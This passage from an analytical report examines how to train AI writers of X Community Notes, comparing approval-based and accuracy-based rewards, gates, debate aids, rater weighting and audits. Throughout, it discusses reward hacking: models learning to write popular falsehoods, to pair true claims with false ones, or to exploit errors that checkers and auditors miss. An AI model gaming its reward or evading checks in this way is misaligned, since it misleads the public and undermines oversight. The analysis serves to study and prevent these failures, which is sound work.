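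The reply is strongest when there is a clear record, as with the vote count in Los Angeles. But raters sometimes accept evidence against their own side. Hundreds of notes about COVID vaccines, a divisive subject, reached helpful status in a single year. Raters may also reject a correct note for a good reason, for example because it answers a claim that the post did not make.

Part of this dispute is about which notes to display rather than how to train the writer. Li and colleagues argue that volunteers should be the final judges. That does not rule out training a model on accuracy, since raters could still reject its notes. But the training would affect which notes raters could choose from. The Community Writer produces so many of the helpful notes that a bias in its checker could influence much of what the public saw, even if volunteers decided which notes to display.

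Training on ratings doesn't remove the company's influence either. Developers choose the simulated jury, decide which accounts to exclude and set the strength of the training. But outsiders can recompute past bridging scores. To examine an accuracy reward as closely, they would need the checker's instructions, its list of sources and its verdict on each claim.

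## Can approval and accuracy be combined?

The bridging score and the accuracy reward fail on different drafts. Among the four drafts about murder figures, the bridging score ranks the false draft C first, while the accuracy reward cannot distinguish the hostile draft A from the useful draft B. A developer who used both signals could reject C for its error and prefer B to A for its tone. The RLCF proposal by Li and colleagues has no accuracy term, so the developer would have to add one.

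### Adding the two scores

The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

reward = bridging score + w × accuracy

The table uses a weight w of 0.1. Accuracy is 1 for a draft that passes a check and 0 for one that fails. The last column shows a gated reward, which credits approval only if the draft passes the check.

| Draft | Bridging score | Passes check | Weighted sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
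| A: correct, hostile | 0.325 | Yes | 0.425 | 0.325 |
| B: correct, with link | 0.425 | Yes | 0.525 | 0.425 |
| C: false, with real report | 0.490 | No | 0.490 | −0.300 |
| D: data provisional | 0.275 | Yes | 0.375 | 0.275 |

The weighted sum scores B only slightly higher than C. If the starting model writes the four drafts equally often and β is 0.1, training on the bridging score alone would raise C's share of the model's notes from 25% to 55%. Training on the weighted sum would still raise C's share to 31%, and B's to 44%.

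The weight determines how much an error lowers a note's score, and enough approval can make up for the loss. At a weight of 0.1, C would come first again if its bridging score rose above 0.525. The loss is smaller if accuracy is the share of claims that evidence supports. A note with one true claim and one false one would then lose only 0.05, which is less than C's lead of 0.065 over B in approval. The model could therefore learn to attach a popular falsehood to a true statement.

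With a balanced jury and μ at 0.3, bridging scores lie between −0.30 and 0.70. A weight above 1 on the pass-or-fail check would therefore rank every passing draft above every failing one, so the sum would work much like a gate.

Experiments on other tasks suggest that the choice of weight matters a great deal. In Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' experiment, a small weight on relevance improved the model's answers with little loss of precision, but putting more weight on hearts made Meta's chatbot less helpful. Neither experiment used ratings from opposing camps, so a developer of a note writer would have to try different weights and fact-check the resulting notes.

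### Making accuracy a condition

Under the gated reward, C gets −0.30, the lowest bridging score that the example allows. A reward of zero for failed drafts would be too high, because bridging scores can be negative. A true note that both camps disliked could score −0.10, and the model would then learn to write a false note rather than that one.

In the example, the gate removes C and leaves B ranked first. With β at 0.1, B would make up 63% of the model's notes, A 23%, D 14% and C less than 0.1%.

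The gate doesn't stop a draft that is true but misleading, such as the fifth draft, which uses the comparison to 2021. That draft would pass and could then beat B on approval, unless the check also required a note to mention the 8% rise.

A gate also makes a checker's mistakes more harmful. VeriScore was right about only 65% of the claims it rejected. If such a checker rejects a correct note because it cannot find the source, the weighted sum lowers the note's reward by 0.1, while the gate lowers it to the minimum. A model trained with the gate might avoid local or recent events altogether. Developers could reduce this risk by rejecting only notes that the evidence contradicts, but more unsupported claims would then get through.

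X already uses similar checks after a model has written a draft. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* reports that when a draft fails the automatic checks in Collaborative Notes, which include one for accuracy, the system retries up to ten times. Retries can weaken a check. Suppose the check wrongly accepts one false draft in ten, and a model has misunderstood a post so badly that every draft is false. If the verdicts were independent, a false draft would be accepted within ten attempts 65% of the time.

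The Community Writer's Screenshot Rejector, which compares a note with images of its sources, has a stricter rule for second chances. Miller and colleagues query it once and, if the note fails, three more times, and the note must then pass all three. This lets through many good notes that failed the first query, but hardly any more bad ones. If a single query wrongly accepts 10% of bad notes, the whole procedure accepts about 10.1%, again assuming independence. A good note that passes a single query 90% of the time would pass the whole procedure 97% of the time.

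The Community Writer also relaxes its Helpfulness Rejector when more users want a note on a post. This makes sense for a filter that predicts approval, but an accuracy filter should probably not be more lenient on popular posts, where an error would reach more people.

A filter that acts only after drafting does not change the model, which writes false drafts as often as before. The filter just blocks those it detects. If developers include the filter's verdict in the reward, the model learns to pass the filter, and it is rewarded equally for getting its facts right and for making errors the filter misses. Miller and colleagues do not say whether their filters' verdicts are used to train CN Grok. Even if the verdicts are not used directly, some of the effect could return through the training data, because any of its own notes that CN Grok learns from have already passed the filters.

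Developers could use one checker in training and a different one afterwards. If a growing number of drafts passed the first checker but failed the second, that would suggest the model was exploiting the first. But two checkers that are built on similar language models and use the same search engine may miss the same errors.

### Limiting the pressure of training

Even a good gate misses some errors, and training can make those errors more common. Suppose 10% of a starting model's drafts are false, and a gate catches 90% of them and rejects no true ones. Suppose also, pessimistically, that every false draft has C's lead of 0.065 in bridging score over every true draft. The table shows the share of false drafts after training to the optimum.

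| β | False drafts without a gate | False drafts among those that pass the gate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 29% | 3.9% |
| 0.02 | 74% | 22% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 88% |

The gate cuts the odds of a false note by a factor of ten at every level of training. With β at 0.05 or more, this keeps the share of false drafts below 4%. With β at 0.01, the model has learned to write almost nothing but errors that the gate misses. A gate therefore works best with a strong penalty for distance from the starting model.

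Gao and colleagues found that stopping training early has much the same effect as a stronger penalty. Both methods lose some of the benefits of training, such as clearer writing and a calmer tone.

A more accurate starting model would help too. If developers first trained the model on accuracy and halved its share of false drafts to 5%, the gated figure at β = 0.05 would fall from 3.9% to 1.9%. The penalty would keep the model close to this more accurate starting point while it learned from the ratings. However, training on approval could still undo part of the improvement, and the accuracy training would have to work for a model that researches its notes.

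Developers can also update the reward model with new ratings of the trained model's notes before training continues. On X this could happen within days, since the platform publishes note outcomes with a 48-hour delay and gives successful AI writers the ratings of their own notes in real time. To correct mistakes that raters share, developers would also have to update the accuracy checker with examples of errors that it missed and people later found.

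### Helping raters find mistakes

Better ratings would address the problem closer to its source. Li and colleagues suggest that two AI systems could debate a note in front of the rater. One would look for misused sources, counter-evidence and faulty logic, and the other would defend the note. The rater would then decide between the two cases instead of investigating alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such tools may make the same mistakes as AI note writers.

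Two studies tested whether this kind of debate helps people judge factual claims. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 34 people who held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims before and after either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a session with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half of the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar comparison on little-known developments in science and technology. Its five experiments with people included 507 participants, and Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements.

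| Claims and participants | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream beliefs | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| COVID-19, sceptical beliefs | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| Science and technology | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 48.8 |

Accuracy rose after debate in all three rows. Among the sceptics, it also rose with a single adviser, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance (p = 0.2). In the last row, the gain was large but accuracy started low, partly because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. After the debate, more than two in five judgements were still wrong.

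The single-adviser results suggest that false notes could mislead raters. When Rahman and colleagues had the adviser argue against a correct judgement, people kept their correct answer only 49.3% of the time. A rater who reads a persuasive false note is in a similar position, with no one to argue the other side and a link that helps only if the rater opens it.

Carro and colleagues also combined the judgements of several people. A weighted vote after debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, which is encouraging for a system that already pools many raters. They also say that debates helped on related questions they had not covered, but the evidence is very weak. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, with a p-value of 1.0.

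Debate would be a less reliable way to improve an automated checker. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. They also cite mixed evidence on using debate in training. In one earlier study, models that debated in front of a weaker AI judge learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another, models trained through debate exploited the reward less than models trained the ordinary way on AI feedback.

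The order of the arguments also matters. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that when two models argue in turn, judges favour the one that speaks second. If the critic always came last, raters might reject too many accurate notes. A platform should therefore show both cases at once, or at least vary their order.

The biggest obstacle is the time debates would take raters. The sessions run by Rahman and colleagues took about 11 minutes each, so ten raters would need almost two hours for a single note. In June 2026, the Community Writer submitted notes on about 37,600 posts from its four main feeds. At that rate, debates for all of them would take volunteers about 69,000 hours. A short written exchange like the one used by Carro and colleagues, with at most 600 words in total, would take perhaps two or three minutes to read. Even that is long for someone scrolling, so X might show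 debates only for notes near the helpful threshold or notes on which raters and an accuracy checker disagree.

The reward model must also be able to predict the better ratings, or they won't improve training. If raters reject draft C because a debate helped them notice the wrong year in its source, the reward model would need the linked page or the debate as an input to learn why.

### Giving careful raters more weight

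X could also get more from the ratings it has. After the bridging algorithm accounts for leniency and viewpoint, it treats all remaining raters as equally informative about a note. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add one number per rater, ρ_u, to the formula for a predicted rating:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u · i_n + f_u · f_n

They estimate ρ_u from the rater's whole record by subtracting the rater's leniency, the viewpoint term and μ from each rating, then measuring how strongly the remainder rises and falls with the notes' bridging scores. A rater who approves of notes at random, or only out of loyalty to one side, gets a ρ_u well below 1. A penalty pulls ρ_u towards 1, so a newcomer starts with ordinary influence.

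The bridging score then becomes a weighted average of these remainders. If we ignore the penalty on the score and any overlap with the viewpoint term, it is

i_n = Σ(ρ_u × remainder) / Σ(ρ_u²)

Suppose five raters with a ρ_u of 1.2 have remainders of +0.3 on a note, and five with a ρ_u of 0.8 have remainders of −0.1. The current method gives the note the plain average, 0.10, and the new one gives it about 0.135. These weights are realistic, since about 80% of the raters in the data had a ρ_u between 0.79 and 1.21.

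Goyal and colleagues fitted the model to 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. For raters with at least 500 ratings, estimates from two random halves of their records correlated at 0.89, so the estimates seem to describe a stable habit. On notes that eventually got at least 200 ratings, the new method needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the current algorithm to reach the same precision. When the researchers added coordinated groups that voted down good notes from the other side, the squared change in those notes' scores was 8–39% smaller than under the current algorithm.

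Those results use each model's own later estimate as the standard, because nobody knows the true quality of the notes. A model that settled quickly on a wrong score would still do well on this test. Goyal and colleagues also simulated ratings for notes of known quality. When 30% of the simulated raters ignored quality, the new method cut the error in the scores from 0.194 to 0.143. But the simulation was built on the assumption that good raters respond to true quality, so the method only had to identify those raters.

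On real notes, good raters may respond to both accuracy and polish. The method would then give more weight to people who notice both, and less to an expert who objects to an error that everyone else has missed. Goyal and colleagues reply that the expert will gain influence once later ratings confirm the objection, but this depends on other raters eventually learning of the error. The method is a promising defence against careless and hostile raters, but it cannot correct a mistake that most raters share.

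A platform could account for accuracy by estimating ρ_u only from notes that later events had proved true or false, such as notes about a vote count that has since finished. Raters who had approved accurate notes and rejected false ones would then count for more. Goyal and colleagues do not test this version because they deliberately use no outside evidence of truth. This approach would let whoever selects the settled cases influence whose ratings count more.

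Li and colleagues propose changing the algorithm so that the polish of AI-written notes does not outweigh the substance of human-written ones. X could, for example, take into account whether a person or a model wrote the note. This might remove any average advantage that AI-written notes get from their style, but it would not help choose between two drafts by the same model.

### Auditing notes outside training

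All these designs still need a measure of accuracy that the model has not learned to satisfy. Fact-checkers could examine a random sample of notes from before a change in training and another from after it. The number of notes needed in each sample is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false notes before and after. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size. For a rise from 3% to 6%, the result is 7.84 × 0.0855 / 0.0009, or about 750 notes before and 750 after.

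| Rise in false notes | Notes needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 3% to 4% | 5,300 |
| 3% to 5% | 1,500 |
| 3% to 6% | 750 |
| 3% to 10% | 190 |

The study of COVID vaccine notes sampled 205 notes. Comparing two samples of that size would detect a doubling from 3% to 6% only about three times in ten. But a company could afford to audit 1,500 notes. Tian and colleagues cite nine minutes and $4 for checking a biography, and at that rate the audit would take 225 hours and cost $6,000. Difficult notes would take longer, and having a second person check every note would double the cost.

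The Community Writer produces enough notes for this. In June 2026, about 3,500 posts from its main feeds received a helpful note from the system, so it would take about six days to collect 750. But the accuracy of helpful notes depends on both the model and the raters. To see how training changed the model, auditors should also sample unfiltered drafts, which only the developer has. They should compare both versions of the model on the same posts, because otherwise a shift from election posts to scams could look like an improvement in accuracy. They also shouldn't know which version wrote each note.

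An audit of this size can miss rare but serious errors. If auditors find no defamatory note among 750, the true rate could still be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, a system that submits notes on 37,600 posts in four weeks would submit about 150 defamatory notes.

Developers also have to keep the auditors' verdicts out of the reward, because the model could otherwise learn what the auditors tend to miss. A weaker form of the same problem arises when developers use audits to choose between versions. Suppose they train ten versions that all write 3% false notes, audit 750 notes from each and release the one with the best result. That version would appear to have an error rate of about 2% by chance alone. The developers would need to audit a new sample from it to find out that it was no better than the others.
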